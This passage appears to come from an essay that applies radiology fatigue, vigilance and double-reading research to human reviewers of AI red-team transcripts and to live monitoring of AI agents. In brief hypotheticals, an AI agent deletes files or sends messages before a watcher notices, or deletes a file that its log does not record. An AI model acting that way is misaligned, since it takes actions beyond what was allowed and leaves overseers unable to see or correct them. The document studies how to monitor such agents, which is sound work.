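The order of the cases may have exaggerated the fall. The first three positions had nearly twice as many detected cancers as the later ones, apparently because radiographers or first readers sometimes alerted a colleague to a suspicious case, and the colleague then read it first. Backmann and colleagues left these positions out of their main models. The next 13 positions still had slightly more known cancers than the rest, about 4.9 per 1,000 readings compared with 4.5 or 4.6. But unadjusted sensitivity still fell after those positions, from 87.8%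 in positions 17–33 to 83.7% beyond position 66, while the rate of known cancers was almost constant.

Laboratory tests gave more varied results. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies in which qualified readers examined sets of images with far more abnormal cases than they would see in normal practice. The table shows the estimated changes from the start to the end of each set, in percentage points. The two studies of 50 mammograms share a row.

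| Images in one session | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 27 women's mammograms | +15 | +8 |
| 50 women's mammograms | −7 (could be chance) | +7 (could be chance) |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 (could be chance) | +27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8 | +5 (could be chance) |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41 | +3 (could be chance) |

The CT result is by far the worst. Each scan had 20 images, which the display scrolled through at a fixed speed. Readers gave the lowest suspicion score to 10% of the scans with nodules in the first 25 cases and to 41% in the last 25. A stricter threshold cannot easily explain a change this large, since specificity barely rose. Rarity can't explain it either, because half the scans contained a nodule. But no patient's care depended on the answers, and the original researchers had designed the studies to answer other questions, such as whether a day's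 work affects accuracy.

### A stricter threshold

A rising decision threshold can explain most of the results in both countries, since it lowers both false alarms and detections. The Norwegian figures fit this closely, as they convert to a d′ (the measure of discrimination) of about 2.8 at both the tenth and the two-hundredth case. In the English data, the threshold also appeared to rise without a matching change in d′.

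A stricter threshold lowers sensitivity more when the reviewer is already strict. If the imaginary transcript reviewer with a d′ of 2.6 raises the threshold enough to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 8%, sensitivity falls by about 2 percentage points. If the rate instead falls from 3% to 1%, sensitivity falls by about 16 points. The first fall is smaller because the reports lost are mostly based on faint signs, which few real failures produce.

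Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English readers resemble the lenient reviewer and that Norwegian radiologists started from a stricter threshold, so the same shift made them miss more cancers. This is possible but hard to check, because England screens women every three years and Norway every two, and the two populations have different risks. Norwegian radiologists flagged more healthy women than English readers did, which suggests a more lenient threshold, although a Norwegian flag leads to a discussion between colleagues, not directly to recall. There may also be no difference to explain, since the Norwegian detection rate fell by about 10% between the tenth and two-hundredth cases, which is well within the English confidence interval.

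The threshold might rise because readers adjust their expectations. *The vigilance decrement* describes a proposal that people overestimate how common targets are at the start of a watch, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. The effect of breaks fits this idea. After at least eight hours away, English readers initially recalled about 5% of women. When the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the average starting rate was 4.7%, which suggests that a short break only partly resets the threshold. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, also found more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

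Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also apply the multiple-decision model, in which people demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. Norwegian radiologists spent a median of 35 seconds on the tenth case and 23 seconds on the 150th. But Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in detected cancers. This may be because experienced readers can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that something in an image looks abnormal.

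Nobody in either country randomly assigned readers to long or short sessions, so some doubt remains. CO-OPS randomised the order of cases, and recall fell over a session whichever end of the batch a reader started from, so the fall was not simply due to more suspicious cases coming first. The pattern also held when the researchers compared only sessions above the same minimum length, which makes it unlikely that the readers who chose long sessions were simply those who always recalled fewer women. But readers could stop when they liked. Someone who felt sleepy after 60 cases could take a break and would not appear in the figures for the hundredth case. The results describe people who carry on because they feel able to, and may not apply to people whose manager tells them to finish the queue.

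### Pace, fleeting signals and breaks

Mammography differs from the clock test in ways that probably protect the reader from a decline in accuracy. In the clock test, the observer could not control the pace or choose when to rest, and each signal vanished almost at once. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has decided. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time if the signals stay in view. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that longer signals are easier to detect, with diminishing gains up to about four seconds. It also reports that detection tends to decline more steeply when events come quickly, and that people do worse when events are irregular, because they cannot rest between them.

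Airport screening falls between these extremes. The bag stays on the screen, but only for a limited time, and a queue may be waiting. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested the 20-minute limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Screeners had at most 20 seconds per bag. The researchers measured detection with the airport's usual simulated threats.

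The two groups detected almost the same share of these threats, 85.5% with the longer limit and 85.7% with the shorter one. Sessions in the first group averaged only 35 minutes, so the comparison provides little evidence about a full hour. Within those sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners examined images quickly. Buser and colleagues also describe an earlier airport study with a similar pattern. Detection there held steady at slower rates, but when screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% of the threats at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

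Speed may not be the whole cause, because screeners partly set their own pace, and someone who is losing patience might both hurry and miss more. Differences between individual screeners also accounted for over five times as much of the explained variation in detection as all the other measured factors together, including time and workload.

Breaks clearly help in tasks that produce a decline. In a 1958 experiment with a version of the clock test, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Breaks seem to do less for accuracy when people control their own pace. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners do a simulated task for 60 minutes, either without a pause or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance did not fall in either group, but those who took breaks felt less distress. In another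 simulation, novices did equally well with long breaks, short breaks or breaks whenever they wanted. Choice may have other benefits. The airport screeners with the flexible 60-minute limit reported more engagement than their colleagues and no more distress.

Breaks also have a drawback in mammography, because readers come back with a lower threshold and recall more healthy women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers work through several batches, up to 200 women in total, with few interruptions and breaks when they choose. Backmann and colleagues were more concerned about the missed cancers and suggest stopping at about 60 or 70 women.

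### Reviewing transcripts and watching agents

Red teamers who read stored transcripts at their own speed, as radiologists read mammograms, should stay accurate for longer than people who watch an AI agent as it runs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. The agent sets the pace, its actions come at irregular intervals, and the one line that reveals a problem may soon scroll out of view. The person watching can read the log later, but by then the agent may have deleted the files or sent the message. If the agent has to stop and wait for approval before any risky action, the task becomes more like reading a mammogram.

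Transcript reviewers may also report less towards the end of a session, even if they can still tell failures from harmless transcripts. This would do little harm to a team that starts by reporting every faint suspicion, but a team that already reports only clear failures could miss many more, as the imaginary reviewer's 16-point drop shows. The right number of breaks also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In breast screening, a false alarm brings a healthy woman back to hospital, but in red teaming it may take up only a few minutes of a colleague's time. If reviewers are most willing to report just after a break, a team worried about missing failures might take breaks more often and accept the extra false alarms.

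Both predictions are analogies, and they may not hold because transcripts are longer and more varied than mammograms. Studies of breast images that take longer to read have mixed results. Chen, Sudin and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, tracked the eyes of 23 readers as they examined 40 layered breast X-rays, at an average of 2.8 minutes each. Blinks grew longer over the session, a sign of tiredness, but accuracy did not change significantly. The equipment forced a pause of about six minutes every 40 minutes, which may have helped keep accuracy steady. Jones, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, had 43 readers assess 125 breast MRI scans. Accuracy tended to worsen when someone read more than 50 in one batch, which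 took between 47 and 65 minutes at the median reading speeds. The readers chose their own batch sizes, so those who read long batches may have differed in other ways.

Greater variety could help or hurt. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which the decline appeared almost immediately when people watched three displays instead of one. In other experiments it describes, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout.

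The length of transcripts is the more serious part of the objection. Mammogram readers in England cut their time per case by a quarter over 200 cases without clearly missing more cancers, perhaps because an expert can take in much of a mammogram at a glance. Nobody can take in a long conversation that way, and a reviewer who saves a quarter of the time by skimming may miss the turn where the model fails. Accuracy should still fall less in self-paced review than in live monitoring, but the mammography results probably understate the risk of long sessions of transcript review.

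A red team could test this on its own reviewers. It would need to shuffle the transcripts first, because many queues put the most suspicious ones at the top, so reviewers would report fewer failures later in the session even if their accuracy stayed the same. Giving two reviewers the same batch in opposite orders, as in CO-OPS, would let the team compare early and late readings of the same transcripts. The main obstacle is sample size. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70% with reasonable confidence, a team would need roughly 300 readings of known failures early in sessions and another 300 late. Detecting a fall as small as the one in Norway would take many thousands of readings.

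## Tiredness from long days, night work and disturbing material

A reviewer who stays accurate through a two-hour session may still do worse at the end of a ten-hour day or after a night without sleep. People use "fatigue" for this decline and also for the emotional strain of spending weeks with violent or abusive material. Radiologists have often measured the effects of long days and night shifts. They have little to offer on the emotional strain, because reading mammograms doesn't involve pretending to be a racist or a bomb-maker, as red teaming can. Closer comparisons for that strain are actors and content moderators, who review harmful posts on online platforms.

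### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, asked 40 radiologists and trainees to look for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before and once after a day of clinical work. After work, the readers were slightly less accurate, their eyes focused less precisely, and they reported more tiredness. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, repeated the comparison with 44 readers searching chest scans for lung nodules. Accuracy fell again, but according to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, only the trainees did significantly worse. Their review also describes a comparison in which eight hours of work made no difference.

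The table compares these results with a study of night shifts. Accuracy is the area under the curve (1 is perfect), except for the chest scans, where it is a percentage.

| Comparison | Readers | Images | Less tired | More tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a working day | 40 | 60 sets of bone X-rays | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Before and after a working day | 22 trainees | 100 chest CT scans | 79% | 75% |
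| Separate groups, one after eight hours' work | 20 in each | CT scans of badly injured patients | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Late afternoon and after a night shift | 12 | 20 sets of bone X-rays | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The loss over a working day looks small compared with the 41-point fall in sensitivity within a single session of chest CT scans in the same format. Krupinski and colleagues suggest that readers may resist fatigue better when they control the display themselves than when it scrolls at a fixed speed.

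Accuracy fell further after a night shift. *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of 12 radiologists at 4 pm on a normal working day and at 8 am after a nine-hour night shift. Eleven of the 12 did worse after the night shift. Together they found 108 of a possible 180 fractures, compared with 124 in the afternoon, and raised false alarms on 7 of 60 normal cases instead of 4. A stricter threshold for reporting fractures cannot explain this, because it would have reduced false alarms, and d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.4. The sample was tiny, but the radiologists had already worked most of a day before the afternoon test, so a comparison with fresh readers might have shown a larger loss.

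The tired radiologists also took 45% longer over each case. Eye tracking showed that their eyes reached the fracture later and that they spent less time looking at the fractures they went on to miss. But in an earlier study, radiologists read the last five scans of a working day 29% faster than the first five. Hanna and colleagues suggest that sleepiness slows people down and impatience at the end of the day speeds them up, although their readers may have taken longer because they knew someone was watching. Either way, a red team can't tell from reading speed alone whether a reviewer is too tired to continue.

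### Errors on real shifts

Hospital records cover many more cases than these tests, but they include an error only if somebody later notices it. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) compares 10,090 scans that 32 radiologists in advanced training read outside normal hours. Senior colleagues found clinically important errors in 2.0% of the scans read during the day and 3.0% of those read at night. The night-time rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of the night to 3.7% in the second.

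Tiredness may affect difficult cases most. *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly 5.9 million imaging studies from an American company whose radiologists work remotely. For advanced studies, the rate of major disagreements with the client hospital's final report rose from 0.15% by day to 0.23% overnight. For common studies, the raw rates were almost equal, at 0.13% and 0.14%. A tired red teamer might similarly judge short exchanges well but make mistakes on a long record of an AI agent's actions.

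The evidence on long shifts and heavy caseloads requires more careful interpretation. Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, studied 4,294 major errors among 2.9 million examinations at a similar company. Errors were more frequent late in shifts and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours, but the number of errors in each hour also depends on how many examinations people read in that hour. Shifts with a major error averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

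A busy shift offers more chances to make an error, so that difference doesn't prove that heavy workloads cause errors. If every examination carried the same small risk, the shifts with errors would average about *m* + *s*²/*m* examinations, where *m* is the mean for all shifts and *s* is the standard deviation. With the reported values of 67.6 and 60.2, this comes to 121, almost exactly what Hanna and colleagues observed. The averages are therefore no evidence that an examination is riskier on a busy shift. A red team that counts errors per shift could easily mistake the same pattern for proof that heavy workloads cause errors.

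*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no harm from night work at a hospital in Shanghai. Senior radiologists corrected 25.1% of junior colleagues' daytime reports and 21.9% of their night-time ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Corrections became less common in the second half of both day and night shifts. But the workload also dropped, from 30 reports an hour early in the night to 10 later on, and the junior radiologists had at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift. The senior radiologists worked nights too, so they may have caught fewer errors when they were tired.

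In breast screening, tiredness over the day may make readers more willing to recall women, the reverse of the pattern within a reading session. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe an analysis of part of the English trial in which women were about 7% more likely to be recalled if their mammograms were read in the evening. Cancer detection did not differ significantly by time of day. In a study of more than 97,000 mammograms by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, reported in The Hospitalist, less-experienced radiologists also recalled more women and raised more false alarms when they had worked more hours that day.

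### Limits on hours and caseloads

Radiologists disagree about whether these results justify fixed limits. Health Imaging's *‘Time has come’ to impose radiology workload, duty limits* reports a proposal by Frank Lexa of the American College of Radiology to cap shifts at ten hours and set an hourly reading limit that depends on the type of case. Opponents reply that nobody knows how many cases a radiologist can read before accuracy falls. A limit on reading speed would also lengthen the working day unless the hospital hired more people. When American hospitals had to cap trainee doctors' hours, the trainees slept better, but patients did not become consistently safer.

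*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) notes that radiology societies have no formal evidence-based recommendations on how to schedule work outside normal hours. Advice from other fields limits staff to three night shifts in a row and nine hours per shift, with at least 11 hours between shifts. Yet the most common schedule for dedicated night teams in children's radiology is seven nights in a row, followed by two weeks off. Staff with only one week off complained that they could not recover in time.

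Taylor-Phillips and Stinton prefer helping radiologists manage their own fatigue to imposing rules on them. They suggest putting safety-critical work early in a shift, but point out that hardly anyone has tested such measures in real reading rooms. In *Take a break*, readers who paused during a two-hour session felt less tired, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

### Playing the attacker

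Emotional strain does not depend on shift length in the same way. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red teaming carries a hazard that content moderation does not. Moderators look at harmful material that somebody else made, while a red teamer plays a malicious user, coaxes the material out of the model, documents it and starts again. Testing for racist output, for example, may mean learning white supremacists' coded language and writing in it. Pendse and colleagues call this work interactional labour.

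Their case that taking part is worse than watching depends mainly on analogies. American veterans who had killed someone in war showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. Actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. In a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, volunteers who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she was not real. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text.

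The text-only result is the closest to typing at a chatbot, but it shows a brief reaction in a laboratory, not lasting harm. Interviews give more direct evidence, with red teamers describing guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. One content worker called it "scarring their brain for money". But participants in an early red-teaming study at the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks. Pendse and colleagues do not directly compare red teamers with moderators, so any extra harm from playing a role is plausible but unmeasured.

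Pendse and colleagues cite a survey by Spence and colleagues in which 93.1% of 188 moderators had moderate to severe distress. The figure may be high partly because of who chose to answer or how the questionnaire defined distress, and a survey of people already in the job can't show how they would have felt without it. More usefully, moderators who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed. Other studies report insomnia, depression and substance use among moderators.

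### Safeguards from other trades

Actors have a routine for leaving a character behind, called de-roling. They do things that remind them who they are apart from the role, preferably in a separate room, and may think of the character as another person whose traits they borrowed. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers who work from home could use a separate username, computer profile and chat application for attacks. They also recommend debriefing, in which colleagues discuss how a session felt as well as which attacks worked.

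Conflict photographers treat disturbing images like radiation and watch for their own signs of overexposure, such as heavier drinking or missed deadlines. Some imagine putting on a raincoat before they start. Moderators shrink pictures or turn off the sound, though muting a clip could reduce accuracy because they may miss a spoken threat. Researchers who study social workers recommend varied caseloads, and a red team could likewise avoid giving one person all the child-abuse or suicide tests.

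Secure employment matters because contractors often lack health insurance and may fear losing work if they complain. One moderator had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist. Confidentiality agreements can add to workers' isolation, although Pendse and colleagues think these agreements may not cover a worker's feelings about the job. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional body, similar to an actors' union, that could negotiate paid time for de-roling and help contractors get health insurance.

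Most of these ideas come from professional practice, with little evidence of how well they work. Pendse and colleagues give no outcome data for de-roling, even among actors. The clearest evidence they cite is for peer support. Spence and colleagues found less distress among moderators who talked to colleagues and among those whose employers made mental health services available. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but counselling may still help, since the most distressed people may be the most likely to seek it. Selection could also affect the peer support result, because people who are coping well may find it easier to talk.

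### Strain and accuracy

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, warn that harmful content can tire red teamers and that repetitive prompt-writing can make this worse, but they give no measurements. Neither they nor Pendse and colleagues report measurements of how emotional strain affects the accuracy of people's judgements. The studies of tired radiologists cannot show this effect, because lack of sleep and distress may affect people differently.

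Strain could make a reviewer report too little or too much. Moderators often become desensitised, and some have adopted the fringe views they were reviewing, so a red teamer might gradually stop seeing milder abuse as harmful. Someone who is constantly on edge might report too much, and someone who skims the worst passages to avoid them might miss a failure there. Stress may harm the devising of attacks more than the reviewing, since persistent, uncontrollable stress can reduce creativity. Pendse and colleagues present the effect on red teaming as a question for future research. A team could study part of it by randomly assigning people different lengths of time on disturbing material and seeding their work with test cases.

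Red teamers who judge transcripts late in a long day or overnight will probably make more errors, especially if they are inexperienced or the transcripts are difficult. The size of the effect is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from people who read images for a living. No comparable prediction is possible about whether disturbing material increases errors. Employers still have good reason to limit both hours and exposure for the workers' sake. Pendse and colleagues compare mental health support to a firefighter's protective clothing, which a fire service provides to prevent burns, whether or not burns would make firefighters worse at putting out fires.

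The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how much exposure is safe. If distress rises in proportion to exposure, halving each person's hours and doubling the number of people would leave the total distress about the same. Sharing the work reduces the total only if distress grows faster than exposure, and the moderator survey does not show which is true. Removing needless exposure helps in either case. For example, a reviewer could see a small, blurred image first and the full version only if the answer is still unclear.

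## What makes two reviewers independent

When one person misses too many failures, a team can have a second person check the same transcripts. How much this helps depends on whether the second person misses the same failures. Teams often keep the two apart and then call them independent, but the word has two meanings. Reviewers are procedurally independent if neither sees the other's answer before giving their own. They are statistically independent if a miss by one does not make the other more or less likely to miss the same failure. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on backup software, criticises the "profligate" use of the term by writers who don't say which meaning they intend.

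A team can make two reviewers procedurally independent by hiding each one's answers from the other. This does not make them statistically independent, because statistical independence also depends on the failures themselves.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each find 80% of failures. If their misses are statistically independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of failures, so the pair finds 96%. Now suppose half the failures are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer finds 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, which is still 80% overall.

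| | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy failures (half) | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard failures (half) | 35% | 35% | 12.25% |
| All failures | 20% | 20% | 6.25% |

Together they now miss 6.25% of failures instead of 4%, although neither has seen the other's work. This is because 35 of every 40 failures that A misses are hard ones. B therefore misses 31% of the failures that A missed, compared with 20% of all failures.

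The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *a* be the chance that A misses a particular failure, and *b* the chance that B misses it. If neither influences the other, the chance that both miss it is *a* × *b*. The joint miss rate is the average of *ab* over all the failures. Statisticians define the covariance of *a* and *b* as the average of *ab* minus the product of the two separate averages, so

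P(both miss) = *m*ₐ*m*ᵦ + Cov(*a*, *b*)

where *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ are the two reviewers' overall miss rates. In the example, the covariance is 0.0625 − 0.04 = 0.0225. It is positive when the failures that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative when A's hard failures tend to be B's easy ones. It is zero if either reviewer finds every failure equally hard.

Working conditions can add to the covariance, for instance if both reviewers tire at the same point in a batch. The English trial reversed the second reader's order to try to prevent this.

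### Separately written programs

Software engineers worked out much of this theory while trying to make programs more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and notes that it was mostly limited to safety-critical systems because it was expensive. People have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply.

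Early supporters of redundant software assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. They imagined choosing programmers at random from a large population and defined an input's difficulty as the share of that population who would get it wrong. Two randomly chosen programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the chance that both fail is higher than independence would predict, and the excess equals the variance of the difficulty. The covariance in the reviewer example is a variance of this kind, because A and B find the same failures hard.

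The size of the error from assuming independence depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. A single program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs cuts this rate roughly a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, the cut would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five under independence. Joint failures are rare in this example even though the programs don't fail independently, so rarity alone is not evidence of independence.

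*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases, with a different set for each program so that the test would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

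Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them.

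Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students disputed the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes their main objections: the programmers had worked casually, the testing was inadequate, and UCLA's own experiment had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answer that UCLA counted identical faults but did not report how often programs failed together. The two counts can differ widely. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, many joint failures came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs that affected the same input.

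Knight and Leveson also point to a later experiment led by NASA, in which 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's did not fail independently either. This answers the charge of casual work better than their defence of their own students does. Stricter methods might still reduce shared failures, but at the time of the reply nobody had run a controlled comparison. They also accept that their result came from one short program and might not apply to others.

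Redundancy still helped in the experiment. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly one. Two reviewers will similarly tend to do better than one, but a team that multiplies their miss rates may greatly overstate the benefit.

Reviewers can also miss the same transcript for different reasons, as the unrelated programming faults suggest. One might not recognise a dangerous chemical, while the other skims because the conversation is long. A team that checks only for shared blind spots would overlook such misses.

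### Deliberately different reviewers

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that everyone comes from the same population and works in similar ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that deliberately use different methods. One team may then find easy what the other finds difficult, so the covariance can be negative. Suppose reviewer A still misses 5% of one half of the failures and 35% of the other half, and B does the reverse. Each finds 80% overall, but only 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75% of failures are missed by both, less than half the 4% that independence would give.

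In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied the theory to people looking for faults, which is closer to reviewing transcripts. They used an experiment on simulated railway signalling software, in which the experimenters trained some computer science students to check code by reading it and others to test it by running it. Each student then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. Among the 27 checkers and 36 testers analysed, the average checker missed 41% of the faults in the first program and 44% in the second, and the average tester missed 47% and 49%.

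For each fault, Littlewood and colleagues multiplied the shares of students who missed it to estimate how often two people would both miss it. The table gives the averages.

| Faults that both would miss | Two checkers | Two testers | One of each | One of each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Second program | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% | 21.7% |

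Pairing a checker with a tester worked best for both programs. For the second program, the pair did better than it would have if the two reviewers' misses had been independent, because each group usually caught some faults that the other usually missed. Checkers missed one fault only 15% of the time, while testers missed it 94% of the time. 81% of checkers missed another fault, but only 28% of testers did. The evidence is limited because there were only 16 faults, nobody actually worked in a pair, and the experimenters excluded 25 of the 88 students they recruited.

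Littlewood and colleagues also proved more generally that if two checkers together would miss as many faults as two testers, a checker and a tester will together miss fewer than either pair, unless exactly the same faults are hard to find by both methods. This holds even if the covariance is positive. For a red team, a mixed pair might be one person who reads an AI agent's conversation and another who inspects the files it changed.

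The condition about equal ability matters. If the original reviewer A is paired with someone who misses half of all failures, whether easy or hard, their misses are statistically independent. But both miss the same 10% of failures, compared with 6.25% for two reviewers like A. A team should therefore compare pairs by their joint miss rate rather than by correlation alone.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing can make each program more reliable but the set of programs less diverse. Training reviewers on the same examples could have a similar effect. If training teaches A and B to find every easy failure but doesn't help with the hard ones, each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 17.5%, but the rate at which both miss a failure falls only from 6.25% to 6.1%. The training is still worth having if only one person reads each transcript. Shared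 instructions can also lead reviewers to miss the same failures.

### Pairing mammogram readers

Reviewers who work separately can still be far from statistically independent. In Norway, two radiologists read every mammogram, and neither sees the other's assessment. In *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024) report that the average reader flagged 70.2% of cancers and the average pair 81.6%, counting a cancer as found if either reader flagged it. Two average readers would have found about 91% if their misses had been independent.

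Much of the gap may come from cancers that nobody could have seen. About 24% of the cancers in the Norwegian data were interval cancers, which surface after a negative screen. Gommers cites studies in which only 17% to 58% of such cancers were visible in hindsight on the earlier images. At those rates, between 10% and 20% of all cancers in the data would have been invisible at screening. If 16% were invisible and the readers' misses among the rest were independent, an average reader and an average pair would have exactly the observed detection rates. Visible cancers surely vary in difficulty too, so this can't be the whole explanation, but the shared misses don't prove that the two radiologists think alike.

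A red team can have the same problem. If an AI agent deletes a file and its log doesn't record the deletion, every reviewer who relies on the log will miss it. Better logging would help more than another reviewer.

Screening programmes usually pair readers at random or for convenience. Gommers's thesis tests whether pairing readers by their past results would work better. One study used 3.6 million real screening examinations from Sweden, England and Norway. It classified readers as high or low on how many cancers they found and how many women they flagged, then compared random pairing with six rules for pairing similar or opposite readers. No rule differed significantly from random pairing, but the estimates were imprecise. In Norway, pairs of readers who were opposite on both measures detected an estimated 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women (confidence interval 5.3 to 8.3), compared with 6.3 for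 random pairs.

The 2024 study, which is also part of the thesis, used a statistical model to get more precise answers. In the model, the chance that a reader flags a case depends on the reader's general tendency to flag cases and on the case's difficulty, which is the same for all readers. This let Gommers and colleagues simulate how any pair would read any case. The table shows the main results for 1.46 million simulated examinations per country.

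| | Sweden | England | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers flagged by at least one reader** | | | |
| Random pairs | 68.0% | 85.4% | 80.7% |
| Similar detection rates | 64.7% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Similar false-alarm rates | 66.8% | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| **Healthy women flagged by at least one reader** | | | |
| Random pairs | 4.74% | 5.76% | 8.30% |
| Similar detection rates | 4.67% | 5.77% | 8.26% |
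| Similar false-alarm rates | 4.50% | 5.51% | 8.03% |

Pairing readers with similar detection rates lowered joint detection in all three countries. This can happen even when reviewers' misses are independent. In a team of four, for example, two reviewers might miss 10% of failures and the other two 30%. If the two strongest work together, the two weakest are left to handle the rest of the work. The first pair misses 1% and the second 9%, for an average of 5%. If each strong reviewer works with a weak one, both pairs miss 3%.

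Pairing readers with similar false-alarm rates reduced false alarms by 3% to 5%. Detection did not change significantly, although the Swedish estimate fell by about one percentage point, so a small loss is possible. No pairing rule significantly improved detection over random pairing. A red team that lets either reviewer report a failure could try pairing people with similar false-alarm rates to save checking time, but the gain would probably be small.

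We can learn little from these results about pairing people with different kinds of skill. In the model, a cancer that is hard for one reader is hard for every other, so the covariance between two readers can never be negative. A pair with one reader who is good at spotting calcium deposits and another who is good at spotting masses might do better than the model allows. Gommers mentions an earlier proposal to pair radiologists who move their eyes differently when searching images, but its evidence came from a test set with unusually many cancers, and screening programmes do not routinely track readers' eyes. Pairing transcript reviewers by expertise would be easier, since a team usually knows who understands malware and who understands medicine.

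### Combining several independent judgements

A team that collects more than two judgements also has to decide how to combine them. If three reviewers resemble A and B, and any one of them can report a failure, the team misses only about 2% of failures. If a majority must agree, it misses 14%, not much better than the 20% that one reviewer misses. A majority rule removes many false alarms, but it does little to catch hard failures because two of the three reviewers have to recognise them.

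Majority voting does harm when most reviewers miss a target. If each reviewer misses a certain kind of failure 60% of the time, a vote among three misses it 65% of the time and a vote among nine misses it 73% of the time. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, adding programs to a vote can likewise make a system less reliable if most programmers fail on some inputs. The same effect explains why the students who sorted blood cells did worse when they voted, even though they had judged the images separately.

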